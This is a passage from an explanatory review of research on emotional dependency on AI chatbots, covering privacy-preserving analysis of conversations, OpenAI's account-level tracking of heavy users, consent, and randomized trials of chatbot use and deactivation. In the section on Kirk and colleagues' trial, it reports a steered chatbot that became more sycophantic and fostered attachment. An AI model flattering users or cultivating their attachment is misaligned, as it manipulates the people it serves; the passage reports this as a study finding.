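Later work by Google researchers confirms that loss of detail is a problem. In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent answer factual questions about WildChat conversations using only the published results. With URANIA's results, it answered 6 percent correctly at ε = 1 and 7 percent at ε = 10. With results from their own system, which sorts conversations by several attributes and publishes an artificial table with similar patterns, it answered 63 and 59 percent correctly. The comparison favors SHIP because they built it for this kind of question, but a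 researcher would need to ask the same kind of question to learn how often loneliness and failed attempts to cut back occur together.

Liu and colleagues' own privacy test was small. They created 100 artificial conversations, one of them sensitive, and checked whether a simple detector could tell from the descriptions if the sensitive one had been included. The detector scored 0.53 against URANIA and 0.58 against the unprotected version, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Both scores are close to guessing, and the difference between them is modest.

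The planted-conversation attack was a harder test. *CLIOPATRA* reports that when URANIA ran on Claude models with ε = 25, 48 percent of the attacker's confident answers were correct, compared with 100 percent against the copy of Anthropic's tool. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a description, so the attacker could no longer rely on the descriptions. At ε = 50, accuracy rose to 65 percent with Claude and 100 percent with Qwen. One of the paper's three authors, Peter Kairouz of Google, also helped to create URANIA, though the results at ε = 50 are unfavorable to it.

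These experiments show that a system can protect people much better than its guarantee requires. At ε = 25, the guarantee allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of about 72 billion, which rules out almost nothing. But the noise made the attacker wrong about half the time.

### Google's study of image generation

Google has since used URANIA on its own customers' data with a far smaller privacy budget. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million conversations from a 90-day period in early 2026 in which people used Google's Gemini chatbot to create or edit images. URANIA sorted the conversations into about 800 groups, and a model answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user wanted people in the picture. The researchers never looked at an individual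 prompt or image.

The total budget for everything they published was at most ε = 0.04. Random sampling helps to explain how it could be so small, because a conversation that never enters the sample cannot affect the results. If a study includes each conversation with probability q and then applies a procedure with budget ε₀, the budget for the full set of conversations is

ε = ln(1 + q × (e^ε₀ − 1))

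With a sample of 1 in 100 conversations, a procedure with ε₀ = 1.6 gives an overall ε of about 0.04. The lower value holds only as long as nobody knows which conversations are in the sample.

The study therefore protects each conversation very strongly, and it still produced specific groups such as "Polaroid-Style Photos with White Curtain Background". But Tucker-Ray and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, define the privacy guarantee for a single conversation, so it gives weaker protection to all of a user's conversations taken together. They also could not tell whether a user came back for another conversation or check the model's labels against the prompts, and they treat their results as rough indications.

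### What a conversation-level guarantee gives a heavy user

A conversation-level guarantee weakens with every conversation a person adds. Removing one conversation can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing all n of a person's conversations can change it by a factor of at most e^(nε). The table shows this bound for the image study's ε of 0.04. If someone starts out 50 percent sure that a person's conversations were in the data, the last column shows how sure the published results could make them.

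| Conversations in the period | ε for the whole person | Highest possible suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 30 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |
| 300 | 12 | over 99.99% |

An occasional user is well protected, and someone with 30 conversations still has a meaningful privacy guarantee. Someone who had three or four conversations a day for the whole 90 days would have almost no guarantee. Such frequent use may be rare for image editing, but a person who depends on a chatbot for comfort could easily talk to it that often.

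Many systems also allow a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, and δ grows even faster than ε as a person's number of conversations increases. With ε = 1 and δ = 1 in a million, a setting Google researchers have tested, the standard calculation gives no guarantee for someone with 15 or more conversations.

These figures are upper limits on how much could leak, and the experiments at ε = 25 suggest that the actual risk could be much lower. However, *CLIOPATRA* assumed that each user contributed a single conversation, so its results provide no evidence about heavy users.

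A heavy user might be exposed despite the noise added to published counts. Suppose a group contains 500 conversations about grief, and 300 of them belong to one widow. At ε = 1, the noise would typically change the published count by about one conversation, while her absence would change it by 300. A neighbor who knew roughly how large the group would be without her could tell that she was in it. Anthropic's tool has no mathematical guarantee, but it has an advantage here because it requires a minimum number of separate accounts in each group. A rule that counts only conversations would allow a group made up entirely of one person's conversations.

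The simplest remedy is to use no more than one conversation per person, so that the guarantee covers everyone equally. But this, like Anthropic's filter for unique users, removes any evidence that people came back to the chatbot.

A better remedy would treat each person's whole history as one record. Liu and colleagues describe this as an open problem for URANIA. In *CALLIOPE*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) designed a successor that loses detail more gradually as the privacy budget shrinks, but they too tested it only with conversation-level protection. They expect that the same tools could protect a person's whole history, but say more experiments are needed to learn how useful the results would be.

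Histories may also be harder to summarize than single conversations. When Chen and colleagues tried to publish the order in which topics came up within a conversation, SHIP recovered short sequences but lost the long ones, even at ε = 10. Nearly all long sequences are rare, and differential privacy hides rare sequences. Someone might move from homework help to confiding in a chatbot every night, try to stop and then return, and a record of that year would also be a long sequence. Researchers could avoid part of this problem by reducing each history to a simple measure, such as its number of flagged months, but protecting people becomes harder as a company publishes new results every month.

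## Automated tracking of accounts inside the company

A company can follow its users over time without letting anyone read their conversations. OpenAI did this in its 2025 study with the MIT Media Lab, which also included the randomized trial. Software labeled heavy users' conversations and tied the labels to their accounts, so researchers could track about 6,000 people for up to three months. Emotional use of ChatGPT held steady or fell for most of them but rose for a small group. OpenAI began tracking people only once they were already heavy users, so the study could easily have missed dependency that developed gradually.

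### How the classifiers worked

Phang and colleagues built 25 classifiers, called EmoClassifiersV1. Each one is a question that a language model answers about a conversation. Five broad classifiers cover loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. Twenty narrower ones cover specific signs, such as a user becoming distressed when the chatbot is unavailable or finding it easier to talk to than friends. The model considers a narrower question only if the answer to a related broad one is yes, which saves computation on conversations about topics such as spreadsheets or recipes. OpenAI ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations.

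OpenAI checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples. The classifiers sometimes mislabel individual conversations, so Phang and colleagues present the results as general descriptions of how people use ChatGPT. Some classifiers also measure the chatbot's behavior more than the user's. One checks whether ChatGPT calls the user by a pet name such as "honey". A model update could make such names more common even if users' behavior stayed the same.

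The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk with ChatGPT aloud in real time, because OpenAI expected speech to encourage emotional use more than text. A preliminary comparison of 398,707 conversations was consistent with that expectation: most classifiers were positive 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. The main study ran the classifiers only on transcripts of Advanced Voice Mode conversations, so it would have missed anything a user confided only by text.

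OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that an automated process returned only the labels and kept no conversation content. The study excluded users who had reported being under 18, which protects minors but leaves out teenagers like those the Drexel researchers studied through their posts about quitting. In the paper's privacy appendix, Phang and colleagues add that OpenAI picked heavy users by message count alone. It used the account identifier to link labels to survey answers, but not to any other information about the person.

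These measures kept employees from reading anyone's conversations but still let OpenAI compute account histories, which was the purpose of the study. A record showing that a user sounded lonely on 40 of the past 60 days is sensitive even without the text of the conversations, and the identifier links it to the account's owner. The appendix gives no deletion date for the labels and no mathematical limit on what the published results could reveal. Users' protection therefore depended mostly on OpenAI following its own rules.

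### What OpenAI found among heavy users

Starting in the last quarter of 2024, OpenAI each day identified the 1,000 people who sent the most Advanced Voice Mode messages. Anyone who made the list joined a cohort of "power users" and stayed in it for the rest of the study. OpenAI also drew a random sample of voice users for comparison.

In mid-November, both groups saw a pop-up survey with 11 questions, such as whether they considered ChatGPT a friend and whether they would be upset to lose access to it. OpenAI received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. The two groups answered similarly, though power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face. Only a minority of either group held these views.

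Power users differed from the random sample more in their conversations than in their survey answers. They triggered every classifier more often, and some more than twice as often. OpenAI then narrowed the cohort to people who had more than 80 percent of their conversations in English, which left about 6,000. Most of them triggered most classifiers rarely or never. The top tenth of users for each classifier triggered it often, and a few people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations.

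OpenAI could compare labels with survey answers only for the approximately 400 people who answered the survey and met the English requirement. People who called ChatGPT a friend were more likely to have conversations that triggered the broad classifiers, and they more often sought support or expressed affection. This is useful evidence that the labels correspond to something users recognize in themselves. But considering a chatbot a friend is not the same as depending on it, and OpenAI surveyed people only once, so it could not check whether those whose labels increased also came to feel more attached. The sample was also unusual because people chose whether to answer and the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, even though Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

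To measure change, Phang and colleagues calculated the daily share of each person's conversations that triggered a given classifier and fitted a straight line to those shares. An upward slope means that a growing share of the person's conversations triggered the classifier. They did this only for people with at least 14 days of use, roughly half of the cohort. Most people's lines were flat or sloped downward, and a small group's sloped upward.

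### Why the trends are hard to interpret

The downward slopes offer limited reassurance because they may partly reflect regression to the mean. People entered the cohort on a day when they talked to ChatGPT an extraordinary amount, and many of them would have talked less afterward anyway. OpenAI selected people by how much they talked, not by how emotional they sounded, but it also found that heavy use was associated with emotional conversations. An unusually heavy day may therefore often have been an unusually emotional one, perhaps after a breakup or a bad week at work.

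The table gives four hypothetical users and the trend that OpenAI's method would report for each.

| What happens | What the method reports |
|---|---|
| Someone enters during a bad spell, with 40 percent of conversations flagged for 5 days, then returns to a usual 10 percent for 25 days | A fall from 27 to 3 percent |
| Someone's flagged share climbs from 5 to 50 percent over the summer, then stays there after they enter in October | No change |
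| Someone goes from 2 conversations a day to 10, with half of them flagged throughout | No change |
| Someone talks to ChatGPT constantly for 10 days, then quits | Nothing, because they have fewer than 14 days of use |

The first user has not become less dependent, and the second became dependent before tracking began. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that adding users to the cohort only after heavy use may have biased their observations. They could have tested for regression to the mean by ignoring each person's first two weeks, or by fitting the same lines for the random sample. To catch the second user's growing dependence, OpenAI would have had to start tracking people when they opened their accounts.

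Measuring the share of conversations that are emotional misses how many there are. The third user has five times as many emotional conversations a day, which could crowd out a great deal of ordinary life, but the share is still 50 percent. OpenAI already counted everyone's daily messages to choose its cohort, so it could have examined the amount of emotional use without collecting more data.

Some of the upward slopes may be chance. Suppose a person has three conversations a day for 14 days in a row, and each has a 10 percent chance of being flagged. Even if nothing about this person changes, the fitted line would rise by 15 percentage points or more about one time in six. Phang and colleagues did not report how many upward slopes they would expect from chance alone. Longer histories would reduce this problem, as would checking whether the same people's flag rates kept rising in a second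 period.

Even a real rise could have several causes. Someone whose father died in November would probably have more conversations about loneliness in December, and might need them. Phang and colleagues had no information about such events and say they could not tell whether ChatGPT's behavior or something in users' lives caused the increases. The study shows that a company can track emotional use by account and that this use is concentrated in a small group. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone in that group was becoming dependent.

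Anthropic has since combined usage records with repeated questions about people's lives. *Wellbeing and AI use* (Anthropic, 2026) found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their well-being than how much they used Claude. According to *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026), the company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September, asking about life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. Six months is long enough for a habit to form, and questions about relationships could reveal harm that never appears in a conversation. However, only 28 percent of the original group answered the second survey, and if people who were struggling were less likely to reply, the results would look too good. The survey also didn't measure dependency directly.

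### OpenAI's weekly estimate

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimate of how many users are attached to ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week, and 0.03 percent of messages, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". OpenAI's guidelines give the example of someone who seems exclusively attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to the idea of dependency as something that crowds out other parts of life.

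Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that 0.15 percent of the more than 800 million weekly users at the time was about 1.2 million people. Gizmodo calculated that 0.03 percent of messages was about 5.4 million a week. Together, these figures imply an average of 4.5 flagged messages per flagged person each week. That average could reflect a million people who each send a few affectionate messages, or a much smaller group who send them all day and many others who send only one.

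Small errors could distort this estimate badly, as with Anthropic's count of severe reliance. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged only 1 user in 1,000, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million people in the estimate would be false positives. The system also misses some people it should flag, and OpenAI does not publish how often either error occurs. The figure is good evidence that the problem is uncommon among ChatGPT's users but could still affect a large number of people.

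Platformer described the 1.2 million as people "developing" a potentially unhealthy bond, but a weekly share does not show whether the same people are flagged each week. The total over a year could range from 1.2 million, if the same people are flagged every week, to about 62 million, if no one is flagged twice. The higher figure is nearly 8 percent of a user base of 800 million. OpenAI could narrow the range by reporting how many people flagged in one week are flagged again a month later.

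A second measurement of the weekly share of attached users would not settle whether things were improving, because the share can fall when ChatGPT gains users. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If the same 1.2 million people had remained attached, the share would have dropped from 0.15 to 0.13 percent without anyone recovering. OpenAI also warns that its definitions and methods will change, so later figures may not be comparable with the first.

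Platformer called for updated figures within six months to a year, to show whether changes to the model had reduced the harm, but so far there has been little to compare. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, contains no new estimate of attachment, and neither does the company's May post on sensitive conversations. In June, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) used aggregated data to show that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time, so the company can evidently measure how use changes.

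*15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 New York Times report on a document that an OpenAI employee leaked to the newspaper. According to the document, 15 percent of ChatGPT chats seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. Asking for advice is far broader than dependency, so the 15 percent figure cannot update the 0.15 percent figure.

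In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that an update had made ChatGPT's responses about 80 percent less likely to break the company's guidelines on emotional reliance. This estimate measures the chatbot's behavior, but a user might be told that friends matter too and still come back every night. Only a record of that person's use before and after the update could show whether the new responses helped.

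### Consent and what users expect

Phang and colleagues believe that ChatGPT users should be told about any experiment on their emotional well-being and included only if they opt in. In the randomized trial, participants explicitly consented to the analysis of their individual data. For the platform study, OpenAI relied on its data usage policy. Users could ignore the survey, but the paper does not describe asking heavy users for permission to label their conversations and follow their accounts.

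There is a reasonable argument for treating experiments and observational studies differently, because an experiment changes what people experience and could make them worse off, while an observational study leaves their conversations unchanged. But the main danger of observation is that people's records could be exposed, and that danger depends on how sensitive the records are and who can access them. People also cannot object to tracking they don't know about.

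Researchers can ask users for permission, but this tends to yield smaller samples. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), 766 people gave informed consent for researchers to link their past conversations to a depression questionnaire. OpenAI followed about eight times as many people, all heavy users, without asking them first. If it had asked, the people most attached to ChatGPT might have been unusually likely to refuse, or unusually eager to help.

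Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users about what they considered acceptable. Eighty-two percent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for emails or social media posts. About a quarter had used ChatGPT for mental health support.

Each person also judged 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations with another organization. The scenarios varied in who received the data, what it was for, and whether the user had agreed. People rated sharing without notice about 4 points less appropriate, on a 100-point scale, than sharing with consent. They rated sharing with notice but no request for consent about the same as sharing with consent. Anonymizing the data and removing personal details each raised ratings by a point or two.

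People were not detectably more comfortable with sharing for research on AI's risks to society, or for assessing mental health, than for personalized advertising. They were also no more comfortable sharing with university researchers than with big technology companies. A company therefore shouldn't assume that users will accept hidden tracking just because it is meant to protect them.

Still, the survey is not direct evidence against OpenAI's study, because every scenario involved handing conversations to another organization, while OpenAI analyzed conversations it already held and kept only labels. Respondents rated sharing higher with consent or notice than when it was secret, but they disliked it in every version. Even with consent, anonymization and the removal of personal details, the estimated rating for a typical scenario was only about 41 out of 100.

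Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, pseudonymous records are still personal data for a company that can link them back to people, as OpenAI could. The regulation permits some reuse of personal data for scientific research with safeguards such as pseudonyms. A label such as "possible dependency" might count as health information, which has stronger protection. A company would then need explicit consent or another specific legal ground, such as a research exemption in EU or national law. OpenAI describes its 2025 research as limited to participants in the United States, so these rules may not have applied.

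### Whether companies have a duty to look

The strongest reason to expect companies to study dependency is that hardly anyone else can. Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of labs hold most of the data on how people use AI. The people at risk are also rare. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15 percent, a random survey of 1,000 users might include one or two of them, and finding 100 would take a sample of about 67,000.

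Companies have not always studied emotional dependency unprompted. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI had never studied emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its project with MIT. The project was prompted by the launch of a voice feature so humanlike that early testers told it "I'll miss you." One of the researchers described the study as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find."

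One objection to such a duty is that it would create a list of people who cannot stop talking to a chatbot. The list would be valuable to blackmailers, and also to a sales team deciding whom to offer a more expensive subscription. Platformer suspects that some AI companies will eventually see emotional dependence as a sign that their product works. Courts could also demand the records. Several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health are proceeding together in California, and OpenAI notes that such cases involve private information that needs careful handling. The lawsuits may also discourage companies from looking for dependence, since evidence that a company knew about a harm could be used against it.

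Tracking also does little good if the company doesn't act on the results. After the 2025 study, OpenAI's safety researchers had the idea of prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some employees considered the study too small and poorly designed. The company set the idea aside for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. By October 2025 it had added the reminders. The criticisms of the study had some basis, but a reminder is easy to add and remove, so weak evidence should have been enough to try one.

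OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one of a user's conversations to another so that ChatGPT can respond more carefully. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It has mentioned biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions, but not emotional reliance. Leaving out emotional reliance is defensible, because a mistaken note about dependency could change how the chatbot treats someone in later conversations, and dependency is usually a less immediate danger than suicide.

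A company can study emotional dependency without keeping notes that affect anyone's conversations. It could tell users about the study, let them opt out, and keep one yes-or-no flag per account per month instead of 25 labels per conversation. After a year, it could publish how many people it had flagged once, how many it had flagged repeatedly, and how many had stopped using the product, then delete the flags. There is a strong case for doing at least this much, but a much weaker one for tracking every emotional cue in every conversation, particularly while the company alone decides whether to publish the results.

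## Randomized trials with consenting users

People who join a trial can agree to let researchers link their conversations to their questionnaire answers each week, which OpenAI never asked of its heavy users. Researchers can also randomly assign the kind of chatbot each person gets. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups at the end is evidence that the chatbot caused it, which researchers cannot get from tracking accounts, however long they do so.

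Trial data is still sensitive when participants consent. Researchers may store a participant's transcripts with their loneliness and depression scores, so a leak could do more damage than a leak of OpenAI's labels. The transcripts may also describe people who did not consent, such as a participant's husband or sister.

The main trials so far kept people in their assigned conditions for four weeks or less. They found signs of attachment and some effects on loneliness, but none showed that a chatbot made people emotionally dependent.

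### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI recruited 2,539 people for their trial, and 981 completed it. For 28 days, each person used one of three kinds of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) for one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended), which made nine conditions.

In the latest version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, social contact, dependence or problematic use. In an earlier version, they had emphasized that voice chatbots at first seemed to help with loneliness. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that an engaging voice or a month of personal conversation makes people more dependent, though it could have missed a modest effect. About 327 of the people who finished the trial were assigned to each kind of chatbot. Without adjusting for starting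 scores, a comparison between two groups of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, but this is only an association because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. A woman whose marriage broke down in the second week might start talking to the chatbot for twenty minutes a day and finish the month lonelier because of the separation. Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as Fang and colleagues did, would not account for this, because she wasn't lonely then. Their finding about impersonal topics and dependence has the same weakness, since it concerns people who chose to talk for longer.

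Participants in this trial averaged just over five minutes of use a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Another trial could test heavy use directly by assigning some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour.

Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use. This was reasonable, because people can't say how much they crave a chatbot they haven't tried. However, the starting score already included any attachment formed in the first few days.

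The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) criticizes this, noting that the changes in loneliness and socializing over the month may reflect trends in the wider population. The weather or the holidays, for example, could have affected everyone's loneliness.

### A chatbot that seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's personality much more directly. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran their own copy of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. They controlled it with a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes a model's behavior along a single trait. At one layer of the network, they replaced the model's internal state h with

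h + λv

where v is the direction for relationship-seeking and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the model was very warm, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal. This method also kept participants from talking the model out of its assigned personality. When simulated users asked it to change its manner, the steered model barely moved, while models that merely had written instructions often gave way.

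The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the population on age, gender and race. Participants talked to a model at one of five doses for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, with a model that either remembered earlier conversations or did not. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 stayed until the last day.

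Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether people would keep wanting the chatbot as they came to like it less, a pattern seen in addiction. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with relationship-seeking models were about 6 points sadder each week that their conversations were over, and this difference grew during the month. They also expressed more interest in future AI companionship. These effects were strongest at λ = 0.5, and the most intensely friendly model produced less attachment. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

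At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 percent did. This is a useful check on the questionnaires because participants had to give up time to do it. But on average, relationship-seeking models did not lead to significantly more goodbyes than cold ones.

Emotional topics had a larger effect on reliance, a score based on whether people wished to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice. People assigned to emotional topics scored 7 points higher than the policy group after the first week and 10 points higher after the fourth. Some of that gap is expected, since a policy topic such as taxes gives people less advice to act on. The growth is more interesting because the researchers assigned the topics and measured the effect in the same people over time.

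The researchers also sorted everyone into one of four groups, based on whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. They put 23 percent in a group showing "signals of dependency formation", meaning that wanting rose while liking fell. That percentage is hard to interpret, because random fluctuations in the scores might have put about a quarter of people in each group.

The comparison between assigned groups is more informative, since random fluctuation should affect both equally. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one, one more person would show the pattern, an increase of about 4 percentage points. For people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one more person for every 11.

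These results are good evidence that a friendlier chatbot makes people more attached within a month, but weaker evidence that it makes them dependent. The researchers measured distress at separation with one question about feeling sad that the week's conversations had finished, and a person can feel sad about that without finding it hard to stop. Distress rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose a paid task as well as a chatbot. Pay cannot explain the difference between warm and cold models, because everyone earned the same rate. Flattery might explain part of the difference, since the steering vector also made the model more sycophantic.

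The researchers also did not find that relationship-seeking models changed people's emotional or social health over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

### Comparison groups without a chatbot

The largest trial with a comparison group took place in France in early 2026 and had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual, which could include using AI. The people who had the conversations enjoyed them, but they became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the comparison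 group and ate more dinners alone.

This trial gave participants unusually strong privacy. According to the analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), participants themselves counted the days on which they had a personal conversation, and the research team never saw what they wrote. The only data were two surveys, four weeks apart. The researchers therefore had to trust participants' counts and could not examine how the chatbots had behaved.

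The French result is the best evidence so far that personal conversations with AI can make people lonelier, but the effect may be small. The researchers planned for 8,000 people to finish, which would have given them an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of only 0.06 standard deviations. Some of the harm could have come from dwelling on personal problems every day rather than from talking to an AI. A comparison group that kept a diary would have helped separate these explanations.

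Two smaller trials gave their comparison groups another activity, and neither found that chatbots changed loneliness. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment in which its first-year students texted a supportive chatbot, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or kept a journal. Only texting another student reduced loneliness, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes the 2025 study of companion chatbots, in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. However, a trial of this size would probably miss any effect much smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, so it does not contradict the French one.

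None of these results measures dependency directly. The French researchers came closest by planning to ask people how many euros they would want to give up generative AI for a week. A high price could mean that someone is attached to a chatbot, or that they need it for work.

### Taking the chatbot away

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, published in November 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. A random half stopped for 14 days and the rest for one day. The researchers included the one-day ban so that both groups would feel they were taking part in the same kind of study.

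A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. It also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, so the researchers could tell if someone had used ChatGPT on a phone instead. This was far more intrusive than the French design, but the researchers did not have to rely entirely on participants' word.

Compared with the one-day group, people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, a small difference. If the groups had started out equally lonely, a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the other group about 53 percent of the time. The two-week group also saw people in person more often and felt more supported, but their general well-being and emotional state did not change significantly. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who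 answered a follow-up survey.

The result needs replication. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations. When a study of that size finds a much smaller effect, the finding is more likely to be an overestimate or due to chance. The researchers also changed their planned main analysis, although an analysis closer to the plan gave similar estimates.

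Together, the French and American experiments suggest that AI can displace human contact, since adding personal conversations made people lonelier and removing AI made them less lonely. But assigning a chatbot and taking one away test different things. Most trials that assign a chatbot show how a new routine begins, while Zhao and colleagues interrupted an established one. The effect of interrupting it depends on what people have to go back to. Suppose a man let his friendships lapse over a year of nightly conversations with ChatGPT. Two weeks without it might leave him even lonelier, and his result would look like evidence that the chatbot was good for him, even though it had caused his isolation.

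The ban also removed every use of AI, not only emotional support. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84 percent of participants, and only 3.2 percent of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some people said they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using a chatbot. So the experiment supports the idea that AI crowds out social contact, but mostly among people who were not relying on it for emotional support.

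Zhao and colleagues also asked about problematic use, and the groups did not differ significantly at the follow-up. Their records of who broke the ban could be more informative. Of the 263 people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 49 had not fully complied, even though they stood to lose an $80 bonus. Breaking the ban despite that penalty would be consistent with use that is "hard to reduce", but a person with a deadline might also do it. The researchers could tell the two apart only if they knew what the forbidden conversations were about.

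### People and harms that trials miss

A month is probably too short to study many cases of dependency. Zhao and colleagues found that the ban reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, while daily time on the service made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that the effects of AI build up slowly, but it is not strong evidence, because early users may differ from later ones in many other ways. Surveys that follow people for a year can detect slower changes, but it is hard to establish the cause without random assignment.

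Trials also include few people who are already dependent. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, 4 percent used AI daily for companionship, social interaction or emotional support before the trial began. That is about 80 people across 20 combinations of dose, topic and memory, or roughly four in each. The researchers could recruit heavy companion users specifically, but then they would have no measurements from before the habit formed.

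The design of the deactivation experiment may have excluded the most relevant people. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which ruled out anyone too attached to an AI partner to accept that offer.

Others join a trial but refuse to share their data. Of the 442 people in Zhao and colleagues' follow-up, 326 provided records of their ChatGPT use. People from the two-week group said they were still using AI much less than the other group, but the records showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or time. Perhaps they had cut back on other AI services, or had misjudged their own use. Researchers who relied only on self-reports to study dependency could mistake a wish to cut back for an actual reduction in use.

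People who leave a trial cause a similar problem. Fewer than 4 in 10 of the people MIT and OpenAI recruited finished their trial. Some may have left because they were uncomfortable with how much they were using the chatbot, and others because it bored them, which would bias the results in opposite directions. In the deactivation experiment, 86 percent of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group, probably because the one-day group's bonus was only $5.71.

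Payment also changes the behavior researchers want to study. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week. This gave participants a reason to return every day even if they did not want to, so the researchers could not tell from regular use who would have found it hard to stop. To find out, a trial could end the required conversations after a month, leave the chatbot available without pay, and record who continues.

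Being observed may also affect the results. People who have just given up AI for two weeks can guess what the researchers hope to find, so they may notice or report more of their social life. The one-day ban reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because participants know how long they stopped using AI.

### The ethics of assigning a possible harm

Researchers can usually defend assigning people to a risky condition only if they are genuinely unsure whether it will help or hurt. Fréget and colleagues met that standard. Before the trial, they described how personal conversations with AI might either reduce or increase loneliness, and they did not predict which effect would be larger. About 6,000 people then spent a month having such conversations, which on average made them lonelier. The next team to propose such a trial will have a weaker claim to uncertainty, and should tell participants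 about the French result before they agree to take part.

Kirk and colleagues also defended their trial on the grounds that people already encounter similar chatbots. They estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their own at λ = 0.28. The trial gave some participants stronger doses, but with safeguards that ordinary users lack. The study passed two ethics reviews. Participants could press a button during any conversation to end it and report harm, and used it only for technical problems. They also received weekly educational material and a full explanation at the end.

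Privacy can make participants less safe. Because Kirk and colleagues ran the chatbot themselves, they could monitor participants' welfare during the trial. The French researchers never saw a conversation, so they could not have noticed if someone told a chatbot they wanted to die. Researchers could reasonably compromise by keeping the transcripts private but sending participants a short weekly questionnaire about their mood and offering help to anyone whose answers were worrying.

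For most of Zhao and colleagues' participants, losing access to a chatbot meant some inconvenience at work, but it could seriously distress someone who relies on one to get through the night. An $80 bonus that depends on full compliance might persuade that person to go without the chatbot for too long. Paying people for each day they manage, and letting them keep what they have earned if they stop, would reduce the pressure.

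These problems get worse in longer trials. To study a harm that takes a year to develop, researchers would have to keep people in the condition suspected of causing it for about a year. To protect participants, they would also have to withdraw anyone who showed early signs of dependency, so they couldn't observe how it would have developed.

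## Long-term surveys and donated chat histories

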